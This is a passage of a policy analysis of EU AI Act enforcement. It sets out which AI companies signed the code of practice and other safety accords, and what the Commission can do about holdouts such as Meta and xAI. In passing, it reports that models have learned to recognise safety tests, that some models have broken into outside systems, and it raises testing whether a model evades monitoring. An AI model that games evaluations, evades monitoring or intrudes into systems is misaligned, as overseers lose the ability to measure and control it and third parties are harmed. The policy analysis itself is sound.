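| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's auditors and board | Signed | Signed |
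| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testers | Not signed | Not signed |

The last row refers to a declaration on AI safety that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

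Across the five rows, Meta stayed out of the arrangements that would have let outsiders examine its most capable models, and signed those that concern finished content or leave the checking to the company. Five decisions are too few to prove a rule, and Google, which signed the full EU code, also stayed out of the Paris Call. Signatures also don't neatly separate cooperative companies from the rest, since Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code in full but attended the White House event without signing the accord.

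xAI's choices follow a different pattern. It let the US government test its models and signed the EU's safety chapter, but avoided the EU's rules on copyright, documentation and labelling. The two holdouts therefore need different incentives. Meta would have to believe that refusing is more expensive than letting the AI Office look closely, whereas xAI already accepts scrutiny on safety and objects to the rest.

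### Remedies and their costs

The Commission no longer has the most direct remedy for holdouts. Article 56 originally allowed it to give an approved code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act, a measure it adopts to put a law into effect. The Digital Omnibus removed that power in July 2026, so Parliament and the member states would have to pass a new law to restore it.

It was never clear that giving the code general validity through an implementing act would have bound Meta. The EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for codes of conduct, which bind only the companies that join them. If the Commission had read the phrase as binding other companies too, Meta would have had a much better legal argument than it had in 2025, because an implementing act may not add duties to the law it implements. Some of the code's rules, such as those on free access for outside evaluators,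 have little basis in Article 55. The code can include them because companies accept them voluntarily.

A company could comply with a harmonised standard without signing anything, and would get a presumption of conformity that the code does not offer. Meta could accept a standard without reversing its public position, and it would matter much less who had signed the code. But standards take years to develop, and the EU has already had to delay other parts of the Act because standards were late. A standard for loss of control might also lock in tests that models have learned to recognise. Companies could still use other means of compliance, so a standard would not rule out holdouts either.

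The AI Office can scrutinize holdouts more closely without a new law. Mätzler noted that it has already set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, all of which could bring it information about a company that volunteers little. The main drawback is the staff time required, since hours spent on Meta because it did not sign can't be spent on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models have broken into outside systems.

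The AI Office would also find it hard to defend using scrutiny to punish a company for refusing to sign, since the Act allows other means of compliance. It can justify asking a holdout more questions where it knows less, which is the reason the Commission gave. It would have a weaker case for asking Meta about matters Meta has already explained in its public reports.

Civil-society groups want the Commission to go further. Uuk reported that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders in a November 2026 open letter to back the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their computation use and evaluation results.

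Verification would help with both signatories and holdouts, since both mostly test their own models. Heavier penalties would also change the decision to sign. In the invented example, doubling the fine to €1 billion makes signing worthwhile once the chance of examination reaches about 14 percent, down from 25 percent. The drawbacks are long court cases and, possibly, less candour. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, and a company that expects every disclosure to lead to a fine may wait until it has to disclose.

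These measures would do little about developers with no significant business in Europe. The letter also asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission already backs a plan by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries have signed it. Such a body could help with Chinese developers only if China took part, and China did not sign the Paris Call.

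With Meta, the Commission could use its power to make a provider's own commitments binding. It would first need evidence of a systemic risk in a Muse model. It could then open a structured dialogue in which Meta could offer, for example, independent tests of whether the model evades monitoring and a fixed deadline for reporting incidents. Once the Commission accepted the offer, Meta would be legally bound to those measures without signing the code or accepting its copyright chapter. The commitments would bind only Meta, so the Commission would need a separate case for each of the other holdouts.
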